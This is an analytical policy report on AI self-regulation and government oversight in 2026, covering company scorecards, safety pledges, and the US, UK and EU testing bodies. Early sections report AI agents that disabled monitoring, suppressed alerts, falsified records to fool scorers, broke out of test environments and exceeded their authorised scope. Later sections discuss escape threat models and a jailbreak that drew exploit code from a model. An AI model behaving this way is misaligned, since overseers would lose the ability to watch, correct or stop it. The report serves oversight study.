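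In November OpenAI announced a central system called Control Room that can halt any research run within 35 seconds. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that a model needs the system's permission before producing an answer, so all models stop if the system fails. The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the run, and in September that decision seems to have taken most of the two hours. But the model that monitors for misconduct can now trigger a stop too, which could remove much of that delay if it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

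Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI probably made the most expensive decision when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Giving up a finished product is better evidence of restraint than an eleven-day pause, although the public learned of the decision from a newspaper.

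Companies disclosed more incidents after training resumed. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (AP, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a test model at Anthropic that submitted visa applications. OpenAI was still working through old records, so a new disclosure doesn't necessarily mean that the latest safeguards failed.

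### Can companies be left to report on themselves?

Supporters of self-regulation can fairly point out that the companies found most of these incidents themselves. Services Australia did not know that anyone had entered its portal. OpenAI searched its records at great expense, published a detailed account of its mistakes and let outsiders examine part of the evidence. No regulator has shown that it could have carried out such a search.

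Heavy penalties could also discourage companies from searching carefully for incidents, because they would expect a fine for each one they found. American aviation regulators deal with this problem by waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, and an AI law could do something similar.

But OpenAI began its large search only after the Hugging Face attack, which came to light because Hugging Face was a technology company that could detect it. A journalist exposed the hijacking of the German website. OpenAI took 29 days to send Services Australia a warning that it could have sent in an afternoon, and a state investigation made public the count of more than 80 cases.

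The record therefore supports compulsory reporting more strongly than it supports government control of testing. OpenAI improved its monitoring and stopped dangerous runs without a regulator ordering it to, but it didn't reliably tell people in time. A duty to report is also a fairly light burden. Even the Trump administration's new task force has warned AI companies that it will not tolerate "delayed notification".

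### From escaped agents to permanent loss of control

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of AI permanently. For that to happen, a system would have to keep running despite every attempt to shut it down, perhaps on computers that nobody could find or switch off. None of the incidents described here came close to that. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and they stopped when staff ended their runs.

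The agents' attempts at concealment were limited too. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the records they examined, but all the cases they saw were small. In the reasoning the researchers read, agents always aimed to trick the automated scorer, not people. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit the idea that they were intent on preserving themselves.

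The incidents make part of the larger argument more believable. According to that argument, an AI system can become dangerous without any desire for power. If it pursues a task persistently enough, it may get around any obstacle, including a person trying to switch it off. The Hugging Face agents got around security controls to pass a test, and hundreds of them cooperated without being told to. The agents that disabled monitoring are even more worrying, because people need monitoring to know when to step in.

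OpenAI replies that the July tests ran without its usual protections. In a later experiment, the models were more than a hundred times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary users get. That is a big improvement, but the number of agents also matters. If 2% of agents broke out without protection and 0.02% with it, a company that ran a million protected agents a day would still have 200 escapes daily. The real number should be far lower, since agents have much less reason to attack anything in ordinary work than in a hacking test with impossible tasks.

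Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. If an agent gets out, its developer can still recover as long as the model runs only on the developer's machines. It would be a much more serious warning if an agent copied its weights to an outside computer and kept working there after the developer shut down the original.

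## Whether companies keep their safety promises

The incidents of 2026 tested how AI companies behave in an emergency. Self-regulation also depends on companies keeping routine promises, such as testing a model before release, publishing the results and protecting the weights from theft. AI companies have made dozens of these promises since 2023, and several groups of researchers have checked whether the companies kept them.

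### Three scorecards

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had asked outsiders to attack its model to find weaknesses. A company scored a point only if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each question separately. They agreed 76% of the time and settled their disagreements with their colleagues.

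The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which signed last, did worst with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but the forum may have attracted companies that were already more careful. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights.

Some of these scores are misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio, although only eight of the 16 made models that could produce them. A zero for protecting model weights may mean only that a company keeps its defences secret. The scores also can't show whether a promise changed what a company did. Every company had published what its models could do, for example, but they might have done so anyway because it is good advertising.

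A company can keep all its promises by promising very little, so Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, compared 12 companies' safety frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states how much harm it is willing to risk, perhaps as a number of deaths. Companies scored higher for firm wording such as "we will" than for "we may consider".

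Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, though older industries took decades to develop the standard used. Even so, a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better without inventing anything. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI published its reasons for every score, so others can check for favouritism.

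The newest scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers both promises and conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. No company scored above a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The best grade for preparing for extreme risks from future AI was a D+.

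The institute isn't neutral. It has campaigned for a pause in AI development, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. But this could affect a grade only slightly, and the institute publishes the evidence that the experts used.

| Company | Met the White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
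|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

All three scorecards rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered, but it had to assume that official reports were true. Its experts rated OpenAI highest on risk assessment. When the institute stopped collecting evidence in June, OpenAI staff had known for about a week that agents were reaching the internet without permission, but no public document disclosed this.

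### Alleged breaches

Outsiders can see some broken promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests), although its draft framework had promised to share such results. xAI published one about six weeks later. The draft had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 scored above them in cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

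Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google had called the first version experimental. It replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. No court appears to have ruled on the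 accusation.

An older promise was easier to check because it included a number. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune magazine reported that the team had never received nearly that much.

Companies sometimes report their own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and found, among other lapses, that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because it thought the deadline had encouraged rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but it also shows how easily a company can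 respond to breaking its own rule by relaxing it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the GovAI website.

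Many readers overlooked an exception in the pledge. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The much broader 2024 exception allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, the same capability threshold without equivalent protection.

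Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the general pledge with narrower ones. These pledges apply to "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will delay until it can make the argument or no longer has a significant lead.
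- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If one competitor is close behind and careless, the policy doesn't require any delay.

The last case matters most in a race, because a team that is far ahead can be careful anyway, as the race model showed, and a team whose rivals are all careful loses little by joining them. If Anthropic proceeds mainly because its rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk assessment.

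Anthropic's main reason was that a company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the federal government had done little about AI safety, and that some of the security it might need was impossible without government help.

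Anthropic also argued that its old policy had partly worked. To comply with it, the company had developed filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it switched on these stricter safeguards in May 2025. But that same month, it amended a footnote so that the matching security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model.

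The new policy kept the existing safeguards and added more disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced in October 2026 that the company had met one goal almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. An outside group checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April Anthropic let the Trust ask for such a review at other times.

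Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were also worried at first, because a pause would have warned the world in a way that a report can't. They came to see the change more favourably because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. But they argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for it.

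Anthropic probably didn't break its old policy, which contained an exception and allowed revisions. It changed the promise before having to make a major sacrifice to keep it. This is still a serious problem for self-regulation, because a pledge to pause is useful only if it still applies when a company badly wants to continue.

A company can also show restraint that it never promised. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may sometimes reward caution, though one day's share price is weak evidence of this. Anthropic can also resume releases at any time.

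### Promises that depend on competitors

Other companies' frameworks contain similar conditions. OpenAI's has a clause on rivals that release dangerous models without comparable safeguards. In 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its decision to adopt its framework's measures might depend on whether other developers did the same. Under its framework, Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the danger counts for less if somebody else's model could already enable it. The Future of Life Institute's experts concluded that all four companies had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

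Each condition is reasonable on its own, because a company that stops while a careless rival carries on may achieve nothing. Together, though, they let the least careful serious competitor weaken everyone's safeguards. That competitor could currently be xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh in the index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The conditions could also raise standards, since Anthropic promises to try to match any better safeguard it could adopt at a similar cost, though it doesn't promise to delay a model while it does so.

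### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry has tried self-regulation for much longer. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care four years later and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow detailed codes on pollution, plant safety and transport. They assessed their own progress, and the association didn't inspect them or expel those that did badly.

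Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They studied about 3,600 American chemical plants, owned by roughly 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Federal law already required plants to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and type.

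Members polluted more than non-members at the start and then improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggested that the programme had given polluters a better reputation without making them earn it. The comparison can't fully prove this, because the companies that joined may have had pollution that was harder to cut. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

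But in another study, the same two economists found that Responsible Care had cut accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. The results may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and appears on the news, while extra pollution harms other people slowly. This fits Trout's argument that market pressure protects a company's customers better than it protects outsiders.

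The association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s. Independent auditors visited each member's headquarters and some of its plants, and members had to publish figures on their safety and pollution. King and Lenox's data end too early to show whether this helped. ISO 14001, a similar international standard that also requires outside audits, offers encouraging evidence. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their pollution more than others. In both schemes the auditors checked how a company managed its pollution, not whether it polluted less than some limit, and the Accord's auditors will have a similar job.

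### When voluntary rules hold

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, did worse on pollution than the nuclear operators' institute did on safety, and the differences between them suggest what voluntary rules need to work. The nuclear institute had a few dozen members, regular inspections and the backing of a federal regulator, while the chemical programme in its early years had well over a hundred members and no inspectors.

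Frontier AI has few companies too, but the American group leaves out some important developers. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework and hadn't done so, including Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made that promise nor published a framework. American companies can put little pressure on a Chinese developer that doesn't belong to their forum, and they could use the clauses about competitors to cite its conduct as an excuse for their own.

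Members also need to see when somebody breaks the rules. A missing model card is obvious within a day, but a poorly designed test or badly protected model weights may stay hidden for years. Vague wording also makes it hard to call even a known failure a breach. Companies could fix part of this themselves by making measurable promises, as OpenAI did when it pledged a fifth of its computing power. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within months of signing a pledge, listing what they did to meet each part of it.

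Outside inspection has begun, but it is still weak. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company had its safety tests independently reviewed as of June 2026, and some outside testers took payment from the company they tested. Anthropic's yearly review covers procedures, not whether its models are safe. The outside access OpenAI agreed to in November and the Accord's audits could strengthen inspection. An auditor publishing a finding that the company disliked would be a good sign.

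The last condition is a credible threat of legislation, which gives companies a reason to set strict rules for themselves. The threat was weak while the White House and Congress both opposed regulation. It has grown since the November elections, although President Trump can still veto a bill. Amodei now writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

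A law can also weaken voluntary promises if it only punishes companies for breaking them. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its published framework. This makes a promise to pause at a precise threshold legally riskier than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Anthropic already has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so breaking its more ambitious voluntary policy may not break the law. Legislators could remove the incentive to be vague by setting a minimum that every framework must meet.

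## Whether governments have the staff, knowledge and independence

A legal minimum for safety frameworks would achieve little unless officials could tell whether a company met it. The evidence is technical, it changes with every model, and the company holds most of it. A government that can't check this evidence has to rely on what the company says, as the public does now.

A public body's capacity to oversee frontier AI depends on money, expertise, access to models, legal power over companies, and independence from both companies and politicians. A shortage of any one can make the others ineffective. For example, testers without legal power may find a serious flaw but be unable to stop the company from releasing the model, while an agency with legal power but no experts may block the wrong model.

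| | CAISSI (United States) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | $80 million to $90 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Expertise | Few staff, but some of the best technical people in Washington | More than three times CAISSI's staff | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them working on other AI policy |
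| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand access |
| Legal power over companies | None | None | Can demand documents, fine providers and order a model's withdrawal |
| Independence | No permanent director; officials asked to report informally to the White House | Part of a ministry | Part of the Commission, which also promotes the AI industry |

The British budget is an estimate from two comparisons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's $10 million was about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which also counted the loan, reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much as CAISI.

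The EU AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to test a model, or appoint outside experts to do so, without the provider's consent. Its expertise is harder to judge. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with safety testing, so it evidently didn't expect its own staff to do all the testing.

### CAISSI's money, leaders and reports

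The Biden administration founded the American body as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Congress gave CAISI a regular budget of $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. OpenAI's search of its old records, at over $500,000 a day, would use up that budget in less than three weeks.

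In the summer, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would raise CAISSI's budget to $20 million and give it a permanent basis in law. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISSI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee and then withdrew it. According to FedScoop, he said nobody could yet know exactly what CAISSI would need. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million.

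More money would mostly go toward hiring people. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the committee that the experts CAISSI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". This could work, since CAISSI has already attracted Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But an expert who plans to return to an AI company in two years may hesitate to anger it.

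CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

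The public also learns less about CAISSI's work than it used to. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explaining why. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of AI models. By August, members of Congress were asking about this. Testing can still be useful when only the company and the government see the results, but outsiders can't tell whether the tests were any good or whether anyone acted on the results.

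In October the news website The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

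The new arrangement might help CAISSI, because officials close to the president may get more money and attention. But it also makes it easier for the White House to soften an inconvenient finding before anyone else sees it. If reports were published, outsiders could at least notice some kinds of interference.

As of early December there seems to be no permanent director and no sign that publication has resumed. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the Accord. The White House has since announced that the companies want their independent oversight committees to meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). The announcement doesn't give CAISSI the job of checking whether they meet that deadline.

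### What UK AISI has changed without legal powers

UK AISI can't order a company to do anything either. It relies on companies wanting its help, and some evidence suggests that they use that help. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to engineering fixes.

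In the same post, OpenAI credited CAISI, the American centre, with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. CAISI's staff can evidently do this work when they have the time and access.

By mid-2026, UK AISI seemed to be finding more weaknesses than CAISSI. Transformer compared the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both companies listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI. The comparison may be a little unfair to CAISSI, because its findings could be classified, but the gap is about what one would expect from the two institutes' budgets.

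UK AISI also has more influence inside its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend their networks, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Its test results can therefore reach people with legal powers. UK AISI still isn't independent of politics. It belongs to a ministry, and ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025 when their priorities changed.

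UK AISI can only get companies to make changes they are willing to accept. Its testers can more easily persuade a company to add a filter, which costs little, than to cancel a product. UK AISI also depends on American companies for access, which American policy can interrupt, as the order against Anthropic showed in June 2026.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to a few trusted organisations that defend software.

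Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees and, as worded, UK AISI's British testers. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Both were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

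Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate.

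Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. This is an argument from marginal risk. If it is right, the ban removed only one source of a danger that other models still posed. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

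CAISSI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Anthropic reports that CAISSI's researchers later tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's experts had a high opinion of safeguards that the government had found inadequate.

Lutnick's legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Under these rules, the Commerce Department can privately send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Just Security, a legal website, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of computer chips and chip-making equipment to China.

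Applying this power to a chatbot was new. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. So the order's validity depends partly on whether answering a question counts as releasing the technology behind the answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model probably isn't an export, because users never see its weights or code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner finished software as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code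 from it.

The letter also went further than one of the rules Lutnick cited. That rule concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but he barred foreigners from everywhere. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, thought the letter was so poorly drafted that it might not restrict access through a chatbot at all. Lawfare, another legal publication, found the likely legal theory at least plausible on its face, but it published that analysis before the letter became public. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never settle the legal question.

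Lutnick signed the letter, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Fall, then CAISI's director, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but his centre's tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

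On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on future releases.

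### The delay of GPT-5.6

While the order against Anthropic was still in force, the two White House offices that Kratsios and Cairncross run asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

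OpenAI gave about 20 partners access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI a green light for the model, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." An executive order of 2 June does rule out mandatory federal licences for AI models. But *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that, a week before the official's reply, Lutnick had written publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

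OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary, and legally it was. But the request would have been hard to refuse, because the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market.

### Speed and expertise

A government can act quickly. California took fifteen months to replace SB 1047, but Lutnick needed only a letter to get the models taken offline the same night. He could act that fast because he used an existing power, consulted nobody outside the government and was dealing with a company that obeyed.

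There is much less evidence that the government acted on expertise. CAISSI contributed to the GPT-5.6 decision by testing the model before its wide release. But in the Fable case, the administration acted on one company's report, then spent the next two weeks working out what the report meant.

Blocking a model before testing it can be sensible when wrongly leaving it available would do more harm than wrongly blocking it. Suppose that an 18-day block costs the model's owner and users $300 million, and that a real flaw would let attackers do $10 billion of damage in that time. Blocking is then worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is real is more than 3%, and officials who know nothing else might reasonably block. But if one day of testing showed that older models could do the same thing, the chance that this model added such a danger might fall to 0.1%, and the block would be a costly mistake.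 These figures are invented, but they show why a few good testers can be worth far more than $10 million a year.

The ban also harmed security, because American defenders lost the models along with everybody else. Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to block releases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. It also warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything.

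### The testing framework of August 2026

The executive order of 2 June also told officials to set up a more regular process, in which companies may volunteer to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The administration finished the details by 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the result as a framework for testing hacking capabilities.

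Very little else is public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The text was still confidential in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. Altman did disclose that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive".

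The government has good reason to keep some of this secret, since a list of the attacks that worked would help attackers. But Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could safely publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. Without them, people may suspect that connections in the White House determined whether a company passed. A small developer not invited to the briefing would also struggle to decide whether to volunteer.

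Timing is another limit. Thirty days is enough for cyber tests, but the laboratory trial of biology novices took eight weeks. Tests before release also come too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Readiness in 24 countries

The United States isn't unusual in having more policy than capacity. An assessment by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (November 2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, covers 24 countries, 13 of them rich. It was a project of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. It rates each country on 22 indicators in six areas, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The two highest ratings mean a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

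| Area | Share of ratings in the top two levels |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability, including for agents and open models | 27% |

More than half of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for laws and policies, but only 7 had them for resources and the ability to carry out policy. Only 6 had a stable system for reporting incidents and near misses, and 5 had one for controlling how people deploy risky systems. On these figures, governments have found it easier to write rules than to build the organisations that would apply them.

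Because the assessment relies on public documents, it may miss a good laboratory that works in secret or overrate a country with impressive plans and no staff. Most of the writing team came from Chinese institutions, and AI developers such as Alibaba and Baidu contributed. The report warns against treating its results as a ranking. None of the 22 indicators measures whether politicians can overrule or dismiss testers, which has been CAISI's main problem apart from funding.

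### When the state is the danger

Some people would rather not fix these weaknesses because they fear a capable state more than an incapable one. The GIS Reports opinion article *The many dangers of AI in state hands* warns that governments could use AI to watch citizens, predict who will commit crimes, fake evidence against opponents and blame a machine for decisions that ruin people's lives. Governments can also exempt themselves from laws that everyone else must follow.

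Most of those dangers come from police forces and ministries that use AI, and they would exist even if nobody tested frontier models for safety. Expanding CAISSI wouldn't improve police surveillance tools. Safety testing does create one such risk, because it gives officials early access to models that can break into computers. An intelligence agency might want to use such a model for its own attacks, and it might prefer that a company not repair the flaws the model finds.

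Political pressure on companies is the more immediate danger. Earlier in 2026 the administration tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a move Lawfare considers legally dubious. The dispute had started when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Burns's removal and the order against Fable 5 followed within months. Amazon's report gave the government a reason for the order, so the order doesn't prove that the government held a grudge. But the government kept its reasons secret, so Anthropic's supporters could easily suspect one.

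OpenAI was on better terms with the White House but still disliked the arrangement. According to Reuters, Altman said extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but he didn't want the government "picking the customers". A government that approves customers one at a time can reward friendly firms and keep the best tools from their competitors without publishing a rule.

Keeping CAISSI small doesn't reduce politicians' power to coerce companies. The administration took Fable 5 off the market with hardly any help from its testers. A weak testing body means that politicians know less about when to use that power.

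The proposed safeguards would limit how officials use that power. One is Amodei's short list of permitted grounds for blocking a model. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks, which would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
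- how easily other people could find it.

A scale like this would have given officials something to check in June. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first point, and a recall would have been hard to justify. But the companies that write the scale would also have their products judged by it, so a public body should probably have the final say on scoring.

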